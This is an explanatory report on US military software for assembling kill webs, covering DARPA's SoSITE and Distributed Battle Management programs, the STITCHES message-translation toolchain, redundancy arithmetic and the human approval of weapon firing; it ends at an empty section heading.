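# Software That Assembles Kill Webs: Automatic Interoperability, Sensor-to-Weapon Pairing and AI Battle Management

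## Kill chains, kill webs and the work given to software

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a military force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. A kill web is a set of sensors, command posts and weapons that can form several kill chains against the same target, so losing one radar or missile battery does not necessarily end the attack. Since the mid-2010s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and the US armed services have built software that assembles these webs from equipment that different contractors designed at different times for different jobs. The software translates messages between systems, proposes which sensor and weapon to use against each target, and drafts plans for commanders.

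Much of this work falls under Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort since 2019 to let forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace share data and act on it. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes CJADC2 as a concept for guiding investment, not a system in itself. The Air Force's share is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). Defense Daily reported that the service introduced ABMS in 2017 as it proposed canceling the replacement for its aging JSTARS radar aircraft. Battle management means the minute-by-minute direction of forces during a fight, below the level of campaign planning.

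### One missile, six steps

In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the kill chain has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The first four terms go back to a 1996 speech in which Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

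Two services carried out the steps together in a test on July 17, 2013. An Army radar system called JLENS tracked a drone standing in for an anti-ship cruise missile, and an Air Force F-15E fighter shot the drone down. JLENS consisted of two tethered balloons, each 74 meters long, that carried radars up to 10,000 feet. Height matters because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile skimming the surface stays hidden from a ship until it is close. By the usual approximation, the distance to the radar horizon in kilometers is about 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in meters. A radar 20 meters above the water can detect objects at the surface out to about 18 kilometers, and one at 10,000 feet can detect them out to about 230.

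Finding means detecting something that may be a target. One of the balloons carried a 360-degree surveillance radar to do this. Fixing means establishing what the object is and where it is, precisely enough to shoot at it. The second balloon's radar supplied the more exact data that a missile needs. Tracking keeps that position current. If the radar loses the object, the crew has to fix it again and may have to find it again.

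The target step can take the longest. Staff decide what effect they want, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the likely harm to civilians, match the available aircraft and weapons to the job, and obtain approval. On a test range everyone knows the target and the shooter beforehand, so the 2013 shot tested this step least. Engaging means getting the order and the data to whoever operates the weapon. JLENS passed its targeting data over Link 16, a common military data link, and the F-15E pilot fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile that intercepted the drone, according to Defense Daily's *Raytheon's JLENS Hits Trifecta, Successful Tests With Air Force, Army, Navy*. Assessing means looking again and deciding whether the target needs a second attack.

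The Army's product manager called the result "a huge success." The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, counted four such demonstrations with different weapons, but its *JLENS* records that all four took place in controlled conditions, with restricted flight paths and test equipment that was not part of the system. JLENS only partly met its requirements for identifying targets, and the testers tried few of the jamming techniques that an enemy would probably use. The shot showed that one service's radar can guide another service's weapon, but how often the chain would work in a war remained unknown.

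Commanders also care about speed. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad on April 7, 2003, after a reported sighting of Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber received new orders at 2:48, and its bombs had left a crater by 3 p.m. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber turned toward the target.

### Why the chains were fixed in advance

For a long time, the easiest way to connect a sensor to a weapon was to put both on the same aircraft. A fighter had to carry its own radar, fire-control computer and missiles because no data link could move the information between separate platforms well enough. The Mitchell Institute (2019), an airpower think tank, makes this point in a study that DARPA commissioned.

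Better data links loosened that constraint and exposed another, the need for engineers to build each connection by hand. In 1996 the Navy began a project, Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air (NIFC-CA), to shoot down cruise missiles beyond a ship's horizon. *Distributed Kill Chains*, a RAND study for DARPA by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, lists five programs in the original chain: the E-2D radar plane, the Aegis fire-control system, the Standard Missile 6, JLENS and a network for sharing radar tracks. Some of these did not exist in 1996, and nobody had designed the older ones to work together. The Navy declared the E-2D's part operational in 2014, eighteen years after the project began. By defining and testing each chain with great care, the Navy produced a small number of chains that it understood well.

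New platforms could be added one at a time. In September 2016 a Marine Corps F-35B detected a target over the horizon and sent the data through its own data link to a ground station. The station was connected to a land-based copy of a ship's missile system, which fired a Standard Missile 6 at the target. In NAVSEA's *Navy Conducts First Live Fire NIFC-CA Test with F-35* (2016), a Navy program manager spoke of merging weapons "into a single kill web."

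Planning routines also kept the chains fixed. An air campaign runs on a daily air tasking order, which tells each crew what to attack and with what. Each order covers about 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so a headquarters usually has five in progress at once, from one being assessed to one still at the stage of broad objectives. When a target turns up too late for the order, staff divert an aircraft or call on one held ready. According to doctrine, a diverted aircraft may carry the wrong munitions and may lack the jamming and escort that a planned mission would have had.

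### What mosaic warfare proposed

In 2017 Tom Burns and Dan Patt, then director and deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, proposed a different arrangement they called mosaic warfare. C4ISRNet's *DARPA's mosaic warfare concept turns complexity into asymmetric advantage* (2017) described it as a replacement for the military's traditional "system of systems" approach. Forces would fight with many small, varied units, combined as the situation required, instead of a few aircraft or ships that each do everything.

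The name "mosaic warfare" comes from a comparison with jigsaw puzzles. Burns told Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, that existing weapons resemble puzzle pieces, each cut to fit one place in one picture, whereas tiles can go anywhere. In his example from ground combat, a robot drives ahead of the main force, spots a tank and sends the coordinates back to a launcher in the rear, which fires. Burns said that this sounded very doable but that the Army could not yet do it, because the interfaces did not carry that kind of information and the Army had no such vehicles to send forward.

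O'Donoughue and colleagues reproduce a 2018 DARPA roadmap with four stages, which differ mainly in when someone decides which systems to combine. In a distributed kill chain such as the Navy's, engineers decide years ahead. In a system of systems, they prepare the equipment for several battle configurations. In an adaptive kill web, a commander selects from a playbook shortly before the mission, with some help from software. In mosaic warfare proper, the force composes new combinations during the campaign, meaning that it joins independently built systems into a working whole for a particular mission. According to the roadmap, human decision-makers limit how far this last stage can grow.

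### The arithmetic of redundancy

Patt based his argument for resilience on the number of possible chains. If every sensor can reach every decision-maker, and every decision-maker can reach every weapon, there are thousands of possible chains, and an enemy who breaks one leaves the rest intact.

A kill chain might have five links: a search radar, a fire-control radar, a radio link, the software at a command post, and a missile. If each works 90% of the time (an illustrative figure), independently of the others, the chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, because all five have to work. If every link instead has two independent options, each with the same 90% reliability, a link fails only when both options fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The resulting web succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

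That result assumes that either option at one link can work with either option at the next. Without these cross-connections, the same ten components make two separate chains, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − 0.59)², or about 83%. If the cross-connections are in place but both halves of the web depend on the same radio link, the success rate is 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 86%. If they also run on the same command software, it drops to about 79%.

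| Arrangement | Chance that all five links work |
|---|---|
| One chain | 59% |
| Two separate chains | 83% |
| Two options at every link, fully cross-connected | 95% |
| The same, with one shared radio link | 86% |
| The same, with shared radio and shared software | 79% |

If a kill web depends on a single radio link that works 90% of the time, the web can work at most 90% of the time, however many sensors and weapons it has.

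A second radio or command post helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. If *c* is the chance that the second option at a link is down when the first is down, the web succeeds with probability (1 − 0.1*c*)⁵. When failures are independent, *c* is 0.1 and the probability is the 95% given above. It falls to 77% at *c* = 0.5 and to 59% at *c* = 1, the same as with no spares. If two command posts run the same program, a bug in it is likely to disable both, so *c* is high for that kind of failure. An enemy can also raise *c* deliberately by jamming a frequency band that both radios use or exploiting a flaw that both computers have.

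In a July 2021 test of the Army's air defenses, two Army radars, two Air Force F-35s and a Marine Corps radar supplied tracking data to a Patriot battery, which intercepted two cruise missile targets, one of them carrying a jammer. CSIS's *In IBCS Test, Patriot, F-35s Intercept Cruise Missile Target* reports that all five sensors sent their data through a single battle network. Losing that network would have cut off all five.

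The Navy ran into this problem during a test off California in August 2025. A global outage of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network left two dozen unmanned boats drifting and stopped operations for almost an hour, according to internal Navy documents that Reuters reviewed and Marine Link (2026) reported. The number of boats gave no protection because they all depended on the same link. The Mitchell Institute wrote that a true mosaic force has "no single points of failure, no single data link." To achieve that, designers have to find the parts that units share and back them up with parts of a different kind.

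### Three tasks for software

The gap between 83% and 95% depends on the first radar being able to feed the second missile. This requires interoperability, the ability of two systems to exchange data and use it correctly. In many operations centers, people still do this work by hand. GAO describes "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read from several screens and type the data into another system, partly because the sources differ in format and classification level. The systems must also interpret the data the same way. If one reports altitude in feet and the other expects meters, the message arrives intact but the missile goes to the wrong height. DARPA's answer was STITCHES, a toolchain that generates the software to translate between each pair of systems.

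Once the data is flowing, somebody has to choose a kill chain. Two options at each of five links make 32 possible chains, and ten options at each make 100,000. Many of those are useless at any given moment because the aircraft is short of fuel, the weather is wrong, the missile lacks the range or another commander needs the radar. The second task is therefore pairing, which means finding the sensor and the effector (anything that produces an effect on a target, such as a missile, a jammer or a cyber tool) that suit a particular target now. DARPA's *ACK* describes a decision aid, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, that searches for such options across the services. Pairing relies on data exchange, because software cannot offer a commander a ship if it cannot read the ship's position and remaining missiles.

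In a 2020 Air Force demonstration of ABMS, ACK compared thousands of options and recommended a combination to the commander, while separate software, STITCHES, carried the messages between the machines, according to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020).

The remaining task is to generate courses of action, which are plans that specify which units do what, where, when and in what order. The pairings that look best individually may not work together, because two strikes may need the same tanker at the same minute, or the first may use up missiles needed for the second. Planning software therefore needs data on which pairings are possible and what each would consume before it can put them in order. In Air Force doctrine, targeting remains a function of command, whoever or whatever drew up the options. Errors also pass from one step to the next. If the translation places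 a radar track two kilometers from the real target, the pairing software will assign a suitable missile to empty sea, and the planning software will build a schedule around that shot.

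## The first DARPA programs: SoSITE and Distributed Battle Management

DARPA took up this work in two programs. Distributed Battle Management (DBM), announced in February 2014, developed planning software for pilots and airborne commanders whose radio links might fail. System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE), announced in March 2015, looked for ways to connect aircraft, sensors and weapons not designed to work together. SoSITE dealt mainly with exchanging data, and DBM with deciding what to do with it.

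### Dividing a fighter among several aircraft

SoSITE grew out of concern about the complexity of military aircraft. Fielding or upgrading an advanced aircraft can take decades and cost billions of dollars. Nils Sandell, then director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, said in Pellerin's *DARPA uses open systems to boost airpower* that the United States was threatening its own technological lead by putting so much into each platform. According to DARPA's *System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation*, a rival can sometimes upgrade its equipment several times while the Pentagon develops and buys a single weapon system.

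Sandell wanted to spread the jobs of one expensive aircraft over several simpler ones. In a SoSITE team, one drone might carry the radar, another the jammer and a third the missiles, while a few piloted aircraft direct them. The drones could enter the most dangerous airspace. A piloted aircraft could switch off its radar, whose transmissions give away its position, and use a drone's instead.

In this arrangement, data that used to travel by cable inside one aircraft travels by radio, which an enemy can jam. The pilot must also direct the drones. Sandell expected automation from the DBM program to do much of that work, with the pilot still making the decisions. He thought the F-35 would be "the last of a kind," but he did not propose retiring it.

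Engineers usually make equipment interchangeable by agreeing on a standard interface. Sandell said that a standard often took a year to agree on and could still shut out new technology that did not fit it. DARPA (2015) compared the aircraft it wanted to a smartphone, with interchangeable functions that would run like apps. This openness also gives attackers more ways in. The program's defenses included placing software at random locations in memory, so that an intruder would not know where to look.

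Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman designed SoSITE's combinations of aircraft, while Apogee Research, BAE Systems and Rockwell Collins built the tools for connecting them. The program completed prototype designs and checked them in simulation during fiscal 2016, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). Lockheed Martin then won a $36.4 million contract for the second phase, MRO Business Today reported. The yearly figures for SoSITE through DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) add up to about $114 million over fiscal 2016 to 2019.

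DARPA planned to begin the flights with missions against enemy aircraft, then move on to strikes on mobile targets. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) added electronic attack and the suppression of air defenses for 2019. A computer model would replace any aircraft or sensor that was not ready to fly.

### The China Lake flights

In July 2018 Lockheed Martin announced the results of flight tests at the Navy's range at China Lake, California. Inside Defense reported that the tests had taken place over the previous year. They connected a ground station, a flying test bed, a C-12 (a small twin-engine transport) and flight test aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin (2018).

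Lockheed's Skunk Works division had built a mission computer for the tests, which it nicknamed the "Einstein Box." The computer ran new software and provided security barriers between the systems connected to it. Engineers could try out a function there before installing it in an aircraft's operational equipment.

Lockheed Martin listed four results:

- STITCHES, DARPA's translation toolchain, composed messages automatically and sent them between systems, including systems with older data links.
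- The aircraft used Link 16 for new kinds of information exchange during flight, which Lockheed called a first.
- Cockpit simulators on the ground exchanged data with live aircraft in real time.
- The team connected the APG-81, the radar on the F-35, to DARPA software that recognizes targets automatically, to reduce the operators' workload.

Lockheed did not list the messages. Pomerleau (2018) reported in *Is the Google Translate of sensor systems coming* that John Clark, a Skunk Works vice president, compared STITCHES to Google Translate turning English into Italian.

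Clark also said that the flights centered on shortening the kill chain, but Lockheed gave no figure for the time saved and described no weapon release, jamming or opposing force. The flights are good evidence that automatically generated translations can work in the air between cooperating aircraft. They do not show how much sooner such a team would fire, or how it would cope with an enemy attacking its radio links.

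They also left open who or what should choose the combination. *STITCHES*, a briefing on the toolchain by Evan Fortunato, describes software that can switch a tracker from one radar to a backup, but only when a person or a separate mission-management program orders the switch. Fortunato called the choice "a hard problem" and placed it outside the project. The version in the briefing did not yet handle the switch reliably.

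### Losing contact with the command post

DBM addressed that choice when communications are jammed. In ordinary air operations, a battle manager, often aboard a radar plane, sees information from many sensors and directs each crew by data link. If an enemy jams the links, each pilot has only what the aircraft's own sensors detect. Jarrod Kallberg, who managed DBM technology development at BAE Systems, said in C4ISRNet's *Comms down don't give up* (2018) that crews often have to abandon a mission when this happens.

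When DARPA (2014) announced the program, it pointed out that much of the existing planning software assumed communications would work. DARPA's *Industry Day Conference for Distributed Battle Management (DBM) Program* (2014) asked for tools that would keep working if communications failed or the enemy shot aircraft down.

Suppose, for illustration, that two aircraft, each carrying one missile with an 80% chance of destroying its target, face two enemy fighters. If the pilots fire at different fighters, they destroy an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If they lose contact and both fire at the same one, the average falls to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

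Putting the same planning program on both aircraft prevents this clash only if both copies start from the same data. If one aircraft detects a fighter that the other misses, the two copies may produce conflicting plans. DBM therefore needed software to keep data consistent between aircraft as well as software to plan.

### What the software knew and what it proposed

Defense Media Network's *Distributed Battle Management* describes a scenario from DARPA's solicitation in which an E-2D radar plane, a drone with an infrared sensor and two F-35s face heavy jamming. The E-2D's radar is useless, the enemy is jamming the tactical data links, and the drone's controllers have lost their satellite connection to it.

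The software first finds the drone a position close enough to the other aircraft to communicate and far enough from hostile fighters to survive. The drone circles there without further instructions until its infrared sensor detects two approaching fighters. The sensor gives the direction of a heat source but does not directly measure its distance, so the software on the E-2D has to process the drone's readings to locate the fighters. It also identifies and tracks them.

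The software then lists combinations of aircraft and weapons, with each one's chance of success, risk and effect on the mission. The battle manager selects the two F-35s. Software aboard those jets helps the pilots find and identify the fighters, launch missiles and assess the result. It can also arrange a "forward pass," in which one F-35 launches a missile and the other takes control of it, to keep the jets safer and raise the chance of a kill.

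The scenario has six aircraft, including the enemy's. But according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to design full-up prototype decision aids* (2016), the program had to prepare for battles with hundreds or thousands of targets.

BAE Systems divided the work between two software programs. CONSENSUS, the situation-awareness software, combined raw sensor data from several aircraft into one shared picture and gave targeting guidance. ARMS, the planning software, helped crews search airspace and attack targets in the air and on the ground. According to C4ISRNet, the inputs included the positions of friendly forces, the mission plan and the current condition of the communications network. The software used these to propose tasks for each member of the team and to work out routes and payload schedules for the drones.

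Knowing the condition of the network mattered most when links began to fail. The software then ranked messages by importance and used the remaining capacity to send the most important ones. If two aircraft could not reach each other directly, it looked for a third to relay the message. According to the company statement carried by ASDNews (2018), aircraft could also exchange roles, and the software kept a consistent record of the mission across all of them. An aircraft that lost contact could work from that record, and its onboard planner could adjust its tasks as the situation changed. The statement does not explain how the software reconciled the plans of two aircraft after each plan had changed separately, which is when a clash like the one over the two fighters would arise.

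Decisions to fire stayed with people. DARPA had asked for "positive human control" from the outset, and Kallberg said that the software could tell a drone when and how to take a shot but could not carry out the shot "without human review." A drone that lost contact with its distant operator could in principle get approval from a nearby pilot it could still reach. If it could reach nobody, it could keep searching, tracking and holding its position, but it could not get a new approval. It is unclear from Kallberg's description whether an approval given before the link failed would still count.

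The pilots had less freedom than the word "approve" suggests, because the software had already chosen which options to show them. A pilot flying a jet under attack has little time to look for a better option. Kallberg presented this as an advantage: "you don't have to figure all this out and also fly the plane."

### Trials in simulation and in the air

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) managed the contracts for DARPA. In May 2016 it awarded Lockheed Martin a $16.2 million contract to build an integrated DBM system for air-to-air and air-to-ground combat. The contract drew two bids and was due to be completed by December 2018, according to Washington Technology's *Lockheed scores $16.2M contract to develop combat management system* (2016). BAE Systems also worked under an AFRL contract.

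DARPA and AFRL first flew BAE's software in early 2018, in an 11-day test with seven live flights. Some runs mixed live and simulated elements, and others were entirely simulated. DARPA's program manager, Craig Lawrence, said the software helped crews follow the situation and assign tasks across the team. According to C4ISRNet, teams of piloted and unmanned aircraft kept a shared picture and common objectives even without full communications.

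Three virtual tests and a live flight test at the Air Force Test Pilot School followed, according to BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020). In the final demonstration, in April 2019, two fighter pilots, each with up to seven unmanned vehicles, planned a strike on ground targets while enemy aircraft opposed them. BAE did not say how many of the vehicles were real and how many were simulated.

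That event came closer to combat than anything Lockheed reported from China Lake, because it had an active opponent. BAE wrote that the software met and exceeded its tests, but it published no count of targets destroyed or aircraft lost, no measure of how much communication the testers cut off, and no comparison with pilots working without the software. A pilot can evidently plan with seven drones in a demonstration, but without that data we can't tell how well, or how much the software helps.

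### What happened to the software

Planners were to wait until the DBM program ended to decide whether to field its software. BAE announced the program's end in September 2020 and said that parts of the system had since been reused separately. Other Pentagon research programs adopted the Information Broker, which determined how to share information over poor links. In its own products and research, BAE reused the routing software and the software that matched weapons and sensors to targets. BAE did not name any aircraft that had entered service with the complete system. Chris Eisenbies, a BAE director, told Munoz (2020) that the underlying methods could be applied to other networks of weapons, and Munoz suggested the Army's Project Convergence exercises as a possible place to use them.

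Some DBM components also went into SoSITE. Before that program ended, there were conflicting accounts of what it was meant to leave behind. Clark told Pomerleau in 2018 that the aim had been to prove a point about speed, not to hand a capability to one of the services. Yet each year DARPA said in its budget documents that it would transfer SoSITE's work to the services. In the 2019 edition, it planned to move STITCHES to an approved Pentagon cloud repository and pass it to several service partners. DARPA cut the program's budget to $14 million for 2020, with fewer flights and more demonstrations of the toolchain.

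Other DARPA programs drew on SoSITE. PROTEUS used its integration principles in tools to help small units assemble forces for urban combat, and Air Combat Evolution built on its technology for experiments with automated air combat. The Air Force's 2020 ABMS exercise included STITCHES. Lt. Col. Jimmy Jones, SoSITE's program manager, said in a statement carried by Solar Daily that new equipment had to work with systems deployed more than 40 years earlier, and that STITCHES let them share data "without system upgrades."

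## How STITCHES generates translation software

STITCHES puts a translator between two systems without changing either system's software. The name stands for System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems, and Apogee Research, one of the SoSITE contractors, developed it for DARPA. It is a toolchain, a series of programs in which each works on the output of the one before. It takes in engineers' descriptions of message formats and produces a program that converts one system's messages into another's. People write the conversions between individual pieces of data, and the software chains them together.

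### The field and transform graph

Engineers enter their descriptions in a database called the field and transform graph. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. Each node here is a field, such as a time, a latitude, a list of detections or an entire message. Fields can contain other fields. In Fortunato's briefing, a sensor's output message contains six fields: the source, the time, the area covered, the probability of detection, the number of detections and the detections themselves.

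An engineer can describe a system's fields without consulting anyone. The sensor's time and the tracker's time are separate nodes, so nobody has to agree on one way to state the time. Engineers need to consult each other when they add a link, or transform, because its author has to know exactly what both fields mean. A link is a short piece of code that calculates one field from another, written in a special language that comes with the toolchain.

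*System of System Integration Technology and Experimentation (SoSITE)* (Shaw, 2016) illustrates this with three organizations that report positions differently. The first uses latitude and longitude, the second uses Earth-centered coordinates that do not rotate with the planet, and the third uses the Military Grid Reference System, which labels squares on a map. If the first and second agree on how to convert between their formats, and the second and third do the same, the first and third can exchange positions without having talked to each other. A British company that uses the British National Grid then needs an agreement with only one of the three to reach them all, so the number of links grows roughly in proportion to the number of formats.

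### A conversion that nobody wrote

The developers' own example concerns clocks. A sensor, a tracker and a display each state the time differently, and engineers have written four links:

- sensor to tracker: subtract 17
- tracker to sensor: add 17
- sensor to display: subtract 36
- display to sensor: add 36

The tracker now has to send its tracks to the display, but no link joins their clocks. A search through the graph finds a path from the tracker's time to the sensor's time and on to the display's. If *t* is the time by the tracker's clock, the path gives

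display time = (*t* + 17) − 36 = *t* − 19.

When the sensor's clock reads 100, the tracker's reads 83 and the display's reads 64. Subtracting 19 from the tracker's time therefore gives the display's time, although no engineer wrote that rule. The path needs only the sensor's definition of time, so the sensor can be switched off or somewhere else.

To translate a whole message, an engineer matches fields in one format with their counterparts in the other, and the toolchain supplies the conversion for each pair. The display's message has no field for the probability of detection, so the translator drops that number.

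Upgrades work similarly. Suppose a new radar adds a detailed profile of each target's echo, which can help identify the target. An engineer writes a link from the new radar's message to the old radar's message, and every system that could use the old radar can now use the new one, but without the profile. If somebody later builds a tracker that can use the profile, it needs a direct link to the new radar's message, because the path through the old format would lose the profile even though every step is valid.

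### From a path to a running program

To build a combination, an engineer lists its systems, the connections between them and the messages each connection carries. The toolchain also has a description of each system, including the programming languages and network protocols it supports and its spare computing power.

The first program to process this material chooses each translator's path through the graph, which checks to apply, how to turn a message into bytes and how to send it. To implement these choices, the compiler first expresses the path in an intermediate language that engineers can read and edit. Every value in this language has a declared type, so the compiler can reject some mismatches before anything runs. The compiler then generates Java or C++ code and turns it into an executable program.

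Paths assembled from separately written transforms are wasteful. One transform may turn bytes into a number, and the next may turn the same number back into bytes. Two transforms may repeat a calculation or copy the same data. The compiler removes much of this redundant work after it has assembled the path. It can do so because the exact systems being connected are known, whereas a general-purpose adapter would have to handle any message that might arrive.

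Tailoring also improves security. The translator blocks interfaces that the combination does not use, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in, and the generated code differs from one combination to another. However, tailoring makes STITCHES less flexible. Systems that translate everything into one common standard can accept a new partner more easily in the middle of an operation, as Fortunato acknowledged, whereas STITCHES has to generate a new translator or have the alternative built in beforehand.

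### Messages that depend on other messages

Adding 17 to a time requires nothing but that time. Other conversions are stateful, meaning that the translator has to remember earlier messages.

Some radars, for example, report one look at an area as a header, several data messages and a trailer, but the tracker may need everything in a single message. In the developers' example, a look can have up to 32 data messages with up to 16 detections each, so the tracker's message has room for 512 detections. The translator starts a new record when the header arrives, adds the detections from each data message, and sends the record when the trailer arrives. For a look with 40 detections, it would combine five messages (a header, three data messages and a trailer) into one.

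If any message in the series goes missing, the whole look becomes invalid. If a radio link loses 1% of messages at random and does not resend them, a series of five fails about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵), and the longest series, with 34 messages, fails about 29% of the time. Translation cannot fix this, because the problem comes from how the radar divides its data.

A stateful transform can also combine sources. To add GPS time to a camera's images, the translator handles the images in order of arrival and stamps each with the latest time it has received. If the GPS receiver reports once a second, a stamp may be almost a second old. Engineers can set other triggers. *Bridging the Interoperability Gap Using Large Language Models and STITCHES* (Garza and Quadri, 2024) describes a translator that sends nothing until a certain field reaches a set value.

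### Equipment that nobody can alter

A system prepared for STITCHES needs a small program that passes messages to the translator, and a computer to run the translator. Much military equipment has no room for either, or its owners cannot change it without repeating years of certification.

For such equipment, engineers put both pieces on a separate computer. The added software communicates with the old system through the protocol that system already uses, so a radar from the 1980s can keep sending what it has always sent. This adds some conversion and one more hop between machines. Fortunato described a way to remove the extra steps but had not adopted it, because it conflicted with an assumption elsewhere in the design. The method is also limited to data that the old system already sends or accepts. If the radar never transmits its signal strength, the separate computer cannot get it.

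### Execution monitors

The generated translator can include execution monitors, which check passing messages against a set of rules. Engineers write these rules into the nodes of the graph, and the toolchain automatically loads them into the monitors. The monitors suppress any message that breaks a rule.

A rule might state that latitude must lie between −90 and 90 degrees. The monitor would then block a latitude of 135, which could come from a swapped field or an intruder. It would still pass a latitude of 35 when the true value was 36, since both are within the range. The number of rules the monitor loads depends on the available computing resources, so a translator on a small computer may apply fewer.

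The translator can also attach a message authentication code, a short value calculated with a secret key. The receiver uses it to confirm that the message came from someone who holds the key and that nobody changed it on the way. The design includes both a monitor and an authentication code because the monitor does not check who sent a message, and a legitimate radar can send nonsensical data with a valid code.

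### How fast the generated code ran

The developers wanted to know whether an automatically assembled path would run as fast as a hand-coded one. Packed messages were the hard case. Shaw showed a position message with no labels that used 32 bits for time and 64 each for latitude and longitude, 160 bits in all. A labeled version of the same message is far longer but much easier to translate.

STITCHES deals with this by adding an unpacked version of each packed message to the graph. The path then runs from the packed source message to its unpacked version, then to the unpacked version of the destination message, and finally to the packed destination message. The developers worried that unpacking and repacking would slow the translator down. In 2016 they compared these generated paths with handwritten code that converted directly between the packed formats, using one simulated radar and four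 trackers whose formats differed from the radar's by varying amounts.

| Difference between the formats | Java, generated | Java, by hand | C++, generated | C++, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 Mbps | 3,005 | 2,889 | 2,897 |
| Time only | 1,972 | 1,967 | 2,891 | 2,889 |
| Latitude and longitude swapped | 1,100 | 1,058 | 1,035 | 1,042 |
| Every field | 685 | 755 | 963 | 898 |

The generated paths ran between 9% slower and 7% faster than the handwritten ones, so going through the unpacked twins had little effect on speed. The translation itself had a large effect, cutting throughput from about 3,000 megabits per second with no change to between 685 and 963 with every field changed. Latency, the delay for each message, ranged from 0.7 to 2.0 milliseconds, and a jet flying at 250 meters per second covers half a meter in 2 milliseconds.

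The figures measure only the translation step. All the programs ran on a single quad-core workstation, so the messages never crossed a network, and the developers had switched off the execution monitors and authentication codes that a military user would want. Even so, translation is unlikely to be the bottleneck over a tactical radio. Link 16 in its standard modes carries at most a few hundred kilobits per second, thousands of times less than the slowest result in the table.

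### The work left to people

Fortunato estimated that preparing a system takes days and that combining prepared systems takes hours. To prepare a system, engineers describe its messages, complete the software that connects it to the translator, and write links to at least one neighbor in the graph. They do this once for each version of the system. Combining prepared systems requires specifying the combination and writing any missing links. The search and code generation that follow are automatic.

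Jones (2019), in *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain*, made a bolder comparison, "minutes to hours vs months to years", and wrote that SoSITE had routinely demonstrated it. That appears to count only the second stage. A team may well build a combination in an afternoon if its systems are already in the graph, but starting from a paper manual adds several days of work. Specifications also grow with the number of systems. One of the developers' examples, a surveillance network with *N* narrow-view cameras, needs 3*N* + 5 connections, or 65 for 20 cameras.

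Describing a system requires documentation of its interfaces, which may be out of date or held by a contractor. Section 804 of the 2021 defense authorization act requires programs to deliver these interface details to Pentagon repositories. According to HigherGov's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming (EWIR)*, a summary of an Air Force budget request, the service's STITCHES team uses those repositories and produces the documentation for programs that cannot do so themselves.

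Whoever writes the links must also know the special language, which Garza and Quadri report most programmers find hard. Garza is a Lockheed Martin engineer who worked on SoSITE. The two write that STITCHES is known both as a tool that can integrate anything quickly and as one that is too difficult to use.

Garza and Quadri tried using a language model to write the links. They took Phi-3, a small Microsoft model that can run on an isolated military network, and trained it further on 1,596 examples derived from 42 transforms they had labeled by hand. The model handled simple requests correctly. On a harder one it called a function that does not exist, and on another it got the mathematics and the syntax wrong. It also wrote a conversion from the position messages that airliners broadcast to a format for military simulators. The syntax was correct, but Garza and Quadri had not checked the calculation.

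Phi-3 dates from 2024, and current models write far better code. Still, one of the two kinds of mistake is harder to find than the other. A compiler catches a call to a function that does not exist, but it does not catch a formula that multiplies the wrong number by pi, which an earlier version of the experiment produced. The resulting translator runs without reporting an error.

### Where translation stops helping

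A translator can rearrange information but cannot create it. A standard military grid reference contains no height, so no translation path that starts from one can give a missile its target's altitude. Translation cannot add precision either. A six-digit grid reference identifies a square 100 meters on a side. A translator may convert it to a latitude and longitude with eight decimal places, but the target may still be anywhere in that square.

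Small errors can add up along a path when each transform rounds its result. A wrong link does more damage because it introduces an error into every path that uses it. For example, GPS time ran 17 seconds ahead of civil time in 2016 because it doesn't include the leap seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to civil time. Another leap second at the end of that year raised the difference to 18 seconds, so a link that always subtracted 17 would have been wrong from January 2017.

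Such an error can spread from one field to another. Software needs the time to convert Shaw's non-rotating coordinates into latitude and longitude, because the conversion depends on how far the Earth has turned. The ground at the equator moves about 465 meters per second, so a clock link that is off by one second could shift a target by up to that distance, even if the position link is written correctly.

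When the graph has more than one path between two fields, software can check whether the paths always give equivalent results. *Multipath verification of data transforms in a system of systems* (Dutertre, Jha and colleagues, 2025), a patent from the research institute SRI International, describes a method that finds the paths, rewrites each as a logical formula and uses a solver to compare them. If the paths are not equivalent, the solver can supply a case in which their results differ. Suppose that, in the clock example, someone adds a direct link from tracker to display and writes "subtract 20." For a tracker time of 83, the old path gives 64 and the new one gives 63, so an engineer knows that one of the links is wrong.

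Comparing paths cannot show which one contains the error. It also misses an error in a link that all the paths share, and it cannot be done where only one path exists. A graph with few links is easy to build but hard to check this way, because it has few alternative paths to compare.

STITCHES also does not choose which combination of systems to use. Engineers can build in alternatives, such as two radars and two trackers, which give four combinations. In the 2016 version, however, a system could belong directly to only one combination at a time. A kill web needs systems to be shared among combinations, and the developers had only an early prototype for that.

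### From DARPA to the Air Force

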